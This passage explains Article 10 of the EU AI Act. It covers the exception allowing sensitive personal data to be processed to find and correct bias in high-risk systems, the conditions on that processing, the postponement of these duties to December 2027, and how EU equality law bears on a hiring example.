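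Checking for bias by race requires data on race, which European privacy law generally forbids companies to process. Article 10 of the Act makes an exception where such data are strictly necessary to find and correct bias in a high-risk system. Sex and age aren't in the specially protected category, so the exception matters mainly for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must also restrict access, pass the data to nobody else and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Deletion protects the people in the records but makes it harder to repeat the test later, which matters because a corrected model can fail on new applicants, as Amsterdam's Smart Check showed.

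These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

The Act comes close to Yann LeCun's view that bias is mainly a problem with data, though it also requires human oversight and accuracy testing. It specifies no fairness metric or acceptable gap. A European version of our company would have to look for bias in its records of top ratings, but whether it could interview 30% of men and 20% of women would depend on the EU's older equality laws. Those laws prohibit a neutral practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.
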